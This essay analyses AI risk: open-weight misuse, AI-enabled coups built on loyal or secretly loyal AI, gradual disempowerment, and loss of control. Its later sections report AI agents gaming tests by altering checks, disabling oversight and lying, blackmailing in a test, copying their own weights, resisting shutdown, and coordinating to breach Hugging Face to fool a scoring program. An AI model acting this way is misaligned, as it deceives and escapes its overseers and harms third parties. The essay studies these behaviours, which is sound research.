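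Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That may be enough time to fix some faults, but anyone who has the weights could still remove the safeguards. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Criminals also trick closed models into helping them, but the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban the user and fix the weakness.

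### A software flaw and an engineered pathogen

Bengio's doubt about the good AIs depends on whether attack is easier than defence, which varies greatly between dangers. Suppose attackers and defenders have the same AI. The times below are invented and generous to the defenders.

| Step | Flaw in a web browser | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders discover the danger | Day 1, by searching their own code | Day 30, when doctors notice unusual cases |
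| AI designs a remedy | Day 2 | Day 31 |
| Defenders finish testing it | Day 7 | Day 120 |
| Most people have protection | Day 21, through an automatic update | Day 210, after factories and clinics supply billions of doses |

In the browser case, an attacker who finds the flaw on the same day has three weeks to exploit it. A single fix then protects nearly everyone permanently. The developer can also search the program for flaws before releasing it, so that the attacker never gets those three weeks. Giving the AI to more people helps here because thousands of small software makers can check their own products.

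For the pathogen, suppose the attacker infects 100 people on day 0 and the number of infections doubles every five days. After t days, the total is

100 × 2^(t/5)

About 6,400 people have caught the disease by the time doctors notice it. If people didn't change their behaviour, it would reach all 8.2 billion of them around day 131, well before most could be vaccinated. A real epidemic would slow down earlier, as people stayed at home or became immune, but many could still die before the vaccine reached them. More AI for the defenders would hardly help, because designing the vaccine takes only one of the 210 days. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei similarly worries that capable models might quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

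The effect of wider access can be put in a simple formula:

expected successful attacks = people with access × share who attack × chance that an attack succeeds

If a thousand times as many people get access to advanced AI and the same share of them attack, the danger stays the same only if defences make each attack a thousand times less likely to succeed. Software makers might approach this by removing the flaws that attackers need. Vaccines cannot reduce the chance of success in this way because they come after the attack has succeeded. The danger also depends on how much harm a successful attack does, which is greater when people die than when a bank loses records it can restore from a backup.

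Both halves of the comparison are more complicated than the table suggests. Defenders can lose their advantage in software if they are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes, which showed where the flaws were, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers can send updates sooner, but this won't protect a clinic that never installs them.

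Defenders can also reduce the attacker's advantage in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI advice is not enough to make a pathogen. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and can track dangerous materials. These controls are the best answer to Bengio's example because they stop attacks early, whichever model the attacker used. Buterin's proposal for cleaner indoor air would also help, since it slows the spread of a virus before anyone has identified it. But these defences must be in place before anyone publishes a model that can help people get round them, and a hostile state with its own laboratories could ignore most of them.

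The lag between closed and open models, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking, helps much more against some dangers than others. Defenders can use the best closed model to find and fix many browser flaws before attackers have an equally good open one, but nobody can prepare billions of vaccine doses in that time against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

This favours judging each model by its abilities. Amodei opposes a general ban on open weights, and points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and use the results to judge whether open release adds too much risk. He admits that China would have to take part. But one general-purpose model may be excellent at both repairing software and designing biological viruses. Developers would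 then need to reliably remove the biological ability before publishing the model, in a way that later owners could not undo with a little training.

### Copies without the means to make the next model

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and publishing weights does not change that, so Bengio would share control of the laboratories instead of copies of their models. Amodei, who disagrees with Bengio about much else, made a similar argument in August. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources spent on them, and that open weights only shift where power is concentrated.

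Models that anyone can download shift power partly towards the owners of chips. If a local newspaper and a cloud company download the same model, the newspaper may run one copy while the cloud company runs a hundred thousand. The difference matters less when a task needs only a few copies. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At such prices, a newspaper could afford to search thousands of public contracts for signs of corruption, but not to run as many copies as a government that was watching every citizen.

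A company that releases open weights can also keep its best model private. It can give away last year's model and use this year's to design the next. In the example of the president, the newspapers and opposition parties would then have good AI, but he might have a much better model. Wide access can prevent domination only while the published models are nearly as capable as the secret ones, so someone with enough chips has to train a frontier model and give it away.

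## Would control of the best AI be enough to seize power?

Suppose a single president or company chief controls the best secret AI model, and nobody gives away one as good. Bengio and Amodei both fear that such a person could dominate a country or even the world. Whether that is possible depends on what rulers need from other people and how much of it AI could supply instead.

### Why rulers need other people

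Even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers make the arrests, officials collect the taxes, and workers produce the wealth that is taxed. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist, so he has to keep many of them on his side.

Coup plotters need people too, though fewer than one might expect. In AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Most soldiers don't want to shoot one another, and they want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already joined, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. A tenth of the army can succeed even if the rest dislike the coup, as long as they don't know that their colleagues do too.

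The public can undo a coup. Davidson mentions officers in Ghana who took power and later handed it back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt coups, since they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. Elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power are a greater danger there. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades before it became an autocracy.

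AI could remove both obstacles. A general wouldn't have to persuade robot soldiers that his side is winning, and a strike couldn't stop an economy that doesn't need human workers.

### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. It identifies three factors that would then make a coup more likely.

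The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers because a hostile country is doing the same. The developers might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operator to judge whether an order is legal. If robots replaced the operator as well as the soldiers, there might be nobody to make that judgment.

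Loyal AI would also be useful to a leader for office work. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI inspectors and prosecutors, a president could enforce every minor tax and planning rule against his opponents while ignoring the same offences by his friends. This doesn't require robots or superhuman AI, so it could happen sooner than anything else the authors describe.

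The second factor is a hidden loyalty to one person. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors had low overall success in detecting such loyalties. A plotter wouldn't need every system to be loyal. Davidson argues that if 10% of a robot army obeyed the plotter and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would win.

The third is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Stix and colleagues warn that an AI company could acquire advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, which only states have had until now, without the democratic checks that apply to a state. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models in 2026 for good safety reasons, and an executive plotting to seize power could give the same reasons for keeping such abilities to himself.

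Exclusive access makes the other two factors more dangerous. A president could ask his AI how to get systems loyal to him into the army without alarming the legislature, and an executive could use his to hide a system's loyalty to him too well for any outside inspector to find.

### A president and a company chief

In one of several coup scenarios Forethought sketches, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and keeps the strongest system for himself. The system plans his party's campaigns, which win landslides, and helps him watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. He then uses it to attack critical infrastructure, blames another country and invokes emergency powers. Eventually so few checks on his power remain that he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition.

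Elected leaders have done much of this without AI, which makes the story believable but also makes it hard to say how much AI would add. A popular president with a weak opposition might succeed without it, and one who faced independent courts and a hostile press might fail even with excellent advice from AI. The president's riskiest moment is the last one, when soldiers could still refuse to keep legislators out of their building, and he would be much safer if he waited until robots had replaced the soldiers.

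A company chief must do more to seize power, because he starts without police or an army. In Forethought's most complete example, the government appoints a man to run a single national AI project, but a private executive could follow the same course. Once AI can improve itself, the project's head gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and has those systems make every later model secretly loyal to him. The army buys the project's drones, tanks and communication networks, since nobody else's are nearly as good. When the president starts to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head orders the robots to surround the White House.

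He needs at least four things to go right. His staff must not expose him while they still work for him, the inspectors must miss the hidden loyalty, the army must rely heavily on one supplier, and the loyalty must last until he needs it. If each had an independent one in three chance, his chance of success would be about 1 in 81. They aren't independent, because a large enough technical lead would help with all of them, so his actual chance should be higher. Even so, the president needs fewer of these steps and already has the legal authority to command the army.

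Both plans also assume that the AI keeps obeying the plotter, which Aguirre, for one, doubts.

### How many workers one project could command

The value of exclusive access depends on how much work the AI can do. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. The estimate comes from a simple division:

copies = computing power of the project ÷ computing power needed to match one person

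The top of the range implies a project with about 10²³ operations per second, the capacity of roughly 100 million H100 chips. Nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs, and the estimate uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker, so each copy would do the work of 4.9 people.

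| Operations per second to match one person | Copies | Equivalent human workers | Workers if the estimate is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 49 billion | 490 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 4.9 billion | 49 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 490 million | 4.9 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 4.9 million | 49,000 |

The range of 1 to 10 billion copies covers only the first two rows, which are the most favourable. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. If these estimates were 100 times too high, one project would still have more than twice that many workers in the first two rows, but only 49,000 in the last row, far fewer than the Manhattan Project employed.

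An error of that size is quite possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, which would have to grow almost 60-fold to reach 100 million. If it doubled every nine months, it would reach that level around the middle of 2030. But that growth may not last, because the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

The calculation also assumes that every chip runs copies at full speed. Only about half of OpenAI's chips serve users, and Epoch AI assumes that those chips achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. If half the chips ran copies at 10% of full speed and the rest ran none, there would be one-twentieth as many copies.

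Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* is a useful check because it uses a different method. It counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day's human work, which would make it equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

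Dividing the same computing power by a brain's, taken as 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives about 100,000. These two reasonable methods differ by a factor of 70. The brain comparison gives the lower figure here, so Forethought's estimate could be too low as well as too high. If OpenAI's computing power grew to 100 million H100s and nothing else changed, the 7 million would become roughly 600 million, close to the third row of the table.

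These digital workers could do only what AI could already do in 2025. Forethought assumes that its copies would match people at everything, which is a much stronger assumption than any about chips. A president with hundreds of millions of digital programmers could search every computer in the country for weaknesses, but would still need someone to guard the parliament building.

Sam Altman told a summit in India in 2026 that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. The figures in the first two rows of the table would make this plausible soon after that date, but those in the last row would fall far short.

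### Losing power without a coup

People could lose their power over rulers without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. That need shrinks as AI does more of the work. Nobody has to plan this outcome, since each employer who replaces a worker with a cheaper AI is making an ordinary business decision.

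If people produce 90% of a country's output, a month-long general strike cuts the year's production by up to 7.5%, and the government has to negotiate. If people produce only 5%, the same strike cuts it by about 0.4%, and the government can wait for the strikers to run out of money.

Governments also depend on their citizens for tax revenue. Roughly half the world's output, about $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and governments tax much of that income and what people buy with it. Forethought compares a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil. Oil-funded governments often become less accountable because their revenue no longer depends on whether citizens prosper.

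Oil hasn't always had that effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But voters in a fully automated Norway would depend on those institutions much more than Norwegians do now, because they could no longer threaten to stop working.

This route doesn't require anyone to have a lead. Ten equally good AI companies could replace a workforce just as thoroughly as one, and open weights might speed up the process by making AI cheaper. But AI would have to take over most physical work as well as office work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots still can't do most manual jobs, and every country still needs its workers.

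Unlike a coup, a slow loss of power would give people years to respond. They could demand a share of the income from AI while they still had votes and useful jobs to bargain with. If they waited too long, they would lose that leverage, and a coup would also become easier, since the kind of public discontent that drove Ghana's officers from power would do little harm to an automated state.

### When a lead becomes decisive

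A coup usually requires a lead in AI. The size of lead that gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opponents. A president has to defeat courts, legislators and perhaps part of his own army. A company chief has to defeat his own government, and a state that wants to rule the world has to overcome rivals with nuclear missiles on submarines. An AI six months ahead of all others might therefore be enough for the president but far too little for a state trying to conquer China.

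Present leads, even over China, are probably shorter than a year. But the importance of a lead also depends on how fast the technology is moving:

gap in ability = time lag × speed of progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. Its reason is that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lag would be equal to five years of ordinary progress.

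The paper illustrates this with the twentieth century. If everything after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. A country six months behind its rival would have only just learned of fission when the rival tested its bomb.

However, the leader's advantage doesn't necessarily keep growing. Suppose lab B is two months behind lab A, and A automates its research and becomes five times as fast. B reaches the same point two months later and speeds up by the same amount. By then A has made ten months' worth of ordinary progress, so the gap in ability has grown from two months' worth to ten. After that the gap stays the same, and B can always reach A's present level in two months. The gap would widen further only if progress kept accelerating or A found a way to slow B down. Otherwise, A has two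 months to do something B can't reverse.

Distillation shortens the lag when the leading model is on sale, but it doesn't help competitors copy a model that its developer uses only internally. An executive who wanted power would therefore keep his best model secret, but he would give up sales revenue that helps pay for chips. Competitors who sold their best models could use the money to catch up. Distillation is therefore a strong check on a company that wants customers, but not on a tax-funded government project.

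### How far AI has automated its own research

That calculation depends entirely on the increase in speed, which the companies expect. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leading figures at several companies wrote that AI developers "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much progress would accelerate, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

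*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The investor Tomasz Tunguz points out that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and that OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these figures.

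Tunguz also reports that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute bought only three times as many hours of work. At that rate, each tenfold increase in spending would only double the work. The return may improve as agents make fewer mistakes, but for now these figures suggest that a developer can't speed up its work much just by running more copies.

More researchers might not bring proportionally more discoveries either. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point to an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers have often crowded around a popular idea and neglected better ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades. Millions of copies of one model might do this even more, since they share the same training.

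On the other hand, AI could enormously increase the number of researchers. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier labs at around 10,000, many of whom are not researchers. If even one in a hundred of OpenAI's estimated 7 million digital workers could do AI research, they would outnumber the labs' human staff seven to one. A modest acceleration in the next year or two therefore seems likely, and a tenfold one seems possible but unproven.

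### The discoveries in cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Most governments did not know about the weaknesses before the announcement.

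Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies won't publish their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses. But both companies are working to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

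This is the best evidence so far for Forethought's worry about exclusive access. A private company can learn something of great military value before its own government does. The two companies promptly reported what they had learned, but the government depended on their willingness to do so. A less scrupulous executive could have said nothing and tried to develop a way of reading other people's messages.

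It is weaker evidence that one company could get decisively ahead. Two competitors made the discoveries independently within months of each other, so neither had them to itself for long. They also warn in their statement that American labs are not the only ones. Turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack takes further work, and once people know about the problem they can begin replacing the vulnerable systems.

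The US government gained more than either company did. It heard about both discoveries before foreign governments and its own citizens did, and had a say in what they would be told. In this case exclusive knowledge ended up with the state, as it does in the story of the president.

AI's other successes at hacking, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, also support this. But in the coup by hacking that Forethought describes, an attacker must seize or disable a large part of an automated army at once. No AI has done anything like that, and no country has such an army yet. Defenders would lose their usual head start, though, if the attacker controlled the best model.

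### What intelligence alone cannot do

Some critics doubt that superior intelligence would bring power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI may have none of these.

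Grace was writing about AI systems that try to take power for themselves. Her argument is strong in that case, but much weaker when people use AI to take power. A president already has money, allies and legal authority, and lacks only enough clever and obedient staff. Grace expects the proceeds of AI's work to go to its owners, which is reassuring only if the threat comes from the AI rather than from them.

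She also says the argument depends on how much AI there is. AI that amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AI equal to a million human civilisations probably could. The whole range of uncertainty in the table of copies falls between those two amounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always increased it by using tools. They don't think AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who work with AI. They predict it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

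An AI that can change someone's mind about a policy may be unable to persuade a colonel to commit treason. Experiments on persuasion often ask people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to give a £20 bonus to charity. Bengio's example of GPT-4 winning arguments has the same limitation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of people working with AI to AI alone is less reassuring when only one side has the best AI. People working with AI may well be a match for AI alone, but a president's staff with the best model would be competing against judges and journalists with a worse one. The president could also benefit from an AI no better than a good human strategist, because he could give one to every local candidate in his party. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and robot soldiers would do the most to make a coup possible.

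Physical constraints are a more dependable limit. An executive who wanted to build a secret army would need factories, metals, electricity and somewhere to test the weapons. AI can design a drone quickly, but mining the metal for it would still take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will be fastest in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Because one foundry makes almost all AI chips, nobody can quickly multiply their computing power in secret either.

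A lead in AI would therefore give power over computers and information first, and over territory much later. This again favours people who already hold office, because they have police and soldiers who can act immediately on the results of better hacking, surveillance and political advice. The best AI would probably not be enough for someone without public office or an army, unless they kept a large lead for years or the army had already given AI control of its weapons.

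### The odds, and signs of a decisive lead

Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That averages about 0.35% a year, but the risk should be low while armies and ministries still need people and much higher in the years after they stop needing them.

The number is one researcher's judgement. The historical record can't confirm it, because the plotters in the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 all needed human soldiers. A risk of about this size seems reasonable if it comes mostly from heads of state, who have a shorter path to seizing power than company executives do. Several have followed that path without AI. A risk this large would be hard to justify for executives alone. The estimate also depends on whether leaders would want to seize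 power and what might stop them.

Several developments would show that somebody's lead was becoming decisive.

| What to watch | Warning sign | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between developers | The leader pulls away after automating its research | Leading American companies are usually a few months apart |
| Computing power | One developer has several times as much as the next | OpenAI and Google DeepMind were roughly level at the end of 2025 |
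| Secret discoveries | One company repeatedly finds what nobody else can | Two companies found the weaknesses in cryptography separately |
| Research staff | AI does nearly all the work, and few people remain who could report misuse | People still help with over half of OpenAI's longer successful tasks |
| Armed forces | An army depends on autonomous weapons from one supplier | Armies still depend on human soldiers |

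The last row matters most for a domestic coup. A president with a modest lead in AI and a robot army would be more dangerous than one with a huge lead whose human soldiers might refuse orders.

Computing power is the easiest of these to track, because groups like Epoch AI publish estimates of it. The time by which one developer leads another would be more informative, but outsiders could misjudge it just when it mattered. A company that had automated its research might keep its newest models to itself and go on selling older ones, so anyone comparing the public models would still find the usual gap of a few months.

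## Would the controllers keep control of their AI?

A coup by robot soldiers works only while the robots obey the plotter. A careful company that built superhuman AI first would also need its AI to obey, as would Bengio's public laboratories. Any of them could lose control of their AI.

### Why an AI might protect itself

Someone might deliberately give an AI the goal of protecting itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malice and a belief that humans should have less control over AI among the possible motives. People who grow attached to a chatbot might also remove its restrictions because they think doing so is ethical. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could instruct it to "fend for yourself". Better alignment methods would not help, because the AI would be doing what that person asked. The main defence is to keep powerful models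 away from such people, which is much harder once the weights are public.

An AI could also come to protect itself when nobody wants it to, because it has to keep running to reach almost any other goal. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to save as much electricity as it can in a year, and there is a 20% chance that the staff will replace it on the first day. If the AI counts only the savings it makes itself, then

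gain from preventing shutdown = chance of shutdown × value of the work that shutdown would stop

Preventing the AI's replacement is therefore worth a fifth of the year's savings. The AI would also gain from preventing its replacement if its task were to write novels or win a war. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of theoretical work concluding that capable goal-seeking systems tend to seek self-preservation and power whatever their final goal is.

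The argument has exceptions. An AI whose goal is for the hospital to use less electricity, whether or not the AI itself makes the savings, has no reason to resist being replaced by a better one. An AI with a one-minute task has little to lose from a shutdown, and an AI that puts a high enough priority on obeying the staff would let them switch it off. Alignment researchers would like every AI to have that last property, but they cannot write it directly into a model's weights.

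Bengio and colleagues add that models might pick up a drive for self-preservation from their training text, since people wrote most of it and generally try to stay alive. Developers could probably correct this drive more easily than one the AI needed for its other goals.

### Passing the test without doing the work

An AI trained on rewards learns to do whatever earns them, which may differ from what its developers intended. For example, a company might train an AI to repair software by giving it one point whenever a program passes its tests. If the AI can repair only 70 of 100 faulty programs, it could still earn the other 30 points by altering the tests.

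| What the AI does with the 30 programs it cannot repair | Total points |
|---|---|
| Admits failure | 70 |
| Alters the tests, and nobody checks | 100 |
| Alters the tests, and a checker catches 80% of the cases and deducts a point for each | 52 |
| Alters only the 6 tests where the checker would miss it, and admits failure on the rest | 76 |

Training favours cheating when there is no checker. Adding one discourages clumsy cheating, but training still favours the kind that the checker misses. The company could give half a point for admitting failure, which would halve the gain from each undetected cheat. But then the AI would do better to give up on any program that it had less than an even chance of repairing.

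Researchers have seen real versions of this for a decade. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In another experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

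An AI can also learn the wrong goal from accurate rewards. The same report describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, going to that location had always meant collecting the coin, so nobody could have told from the agent's score that it had learned the wrong goal.

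### What tests found before the summer of 2026

Much of the early evidence came from artificial experiments. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights onto a new server. Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models resisted being shut down before they had finished their tasks, as one would expect from the argument about the hospital.

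According to BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents*, a blackmail test of Anthropic's Claude 4 prompted Bengio to found LawZero. Claude 4 had access to emails that mentioned an alleged affair and a plan to delete the model. BGR says the released version will not try to blackmail users.

These results show that models can behave in such ways, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do so at work. Telling a model to put success above everything else is close to telling it to break rules, and a test that conveniently includes an affair may be more like a film plot than office life. Leading models also often recognise that they are being tested, so they may be play-acting when they behave badly, and their good behaviour is less reassuring too.

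For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected the agents' ability to make them hard to shut down to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

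### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents soon provided evidence from outside a staged experiment. In May 2026, while OpenAI was training a model it never intended to release, copies of the model began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but found ways around both restrictions. One team noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with a resulting security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

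On 8 July, OpenAI started a new round of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents and fewer safeguards than its public models have. The agents had to break into pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and some of those may have been impossible. An agent stuck on one of the 198 set up a new message board and asked for help.

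Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scoring program would check their method as well as their answer, so they divided up the work of finding a way to fool it.

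About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scoring worked. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and got credentials for other systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of their activity.

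Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew then whose model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

The agents gained nothing from it, because most of them already had an answer and OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how they had obtained it.

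### What the attack is evidence for

The attack strongly supports the argument about rewards. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems became more frequent during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, and that training then reinforced them. During the attack, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that nobody had solved, where cheating was the only way left to score.

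It gives mixed support to the argument about self-preservation. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is how goal-seeking systems would behave according to the theory. But others deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for the rest. An AI that valued survival for its own sake would not do that, though one that valued survival only as a means might if someone else could finish the job.

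The agents also influenced one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent wrote that it could. A few refused and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. If a few persistent copies of a model can recruit the others, a developer may therefore have a problem even when most copies are well behaved.

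The main model was unusually persistent, and Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. But the behaviour was not unique to one model. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, a model from the same family as Astra found a security key left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

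The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames poor security. Every agent could reach a shared component with network access, although engineers have known for 30 years to expect such barriers to fail. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* instead criticizes OpenAI for treating a deeper problem as routine. Horatau is right that an ordinary precaution would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. They also got through partly by finding flaws that nobody knew about, and a superhuman AI would presumably find more.

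OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them, 11 days after the first message on the new board, so this was not a full loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a full loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the AI the opportunity. In July, the agents had the tendency and the opportunity but lacked the ability to keep going against determined opposition. The attack had already weakened by 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended.

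Most of what anyone knows about this comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July, which left out the earlier warnings and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But the investigators took no payment, and they say that no removal mattered to their conclusions except where they noted it.

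OpenAI does not claim to have solved the problem. It calls the attack a "warning shot" and admits that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be". When it published its account in late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic, its main competitor, is no further ahead, since Hubinger has admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

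### Reasons to think the danger is smaller

About a billion people use AI, and almost all of that use is uneventful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that asked them to break into software without the usual protections in place on the agents. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

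This is good evidence that developers can make present models much safer with methods they already have. How safe they become depends on the starting rate and the number of uses. If an AI without protections would attack something in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in a thousand, and a company that starts 100,000 runs would still have about 100 attacks. A clean record also doesn't always show that an AI would behave well if it had the chance to misbehave. At most about 6% of the agents in the July tests used the message board, but nearly all of those active on it during the attack joined in.

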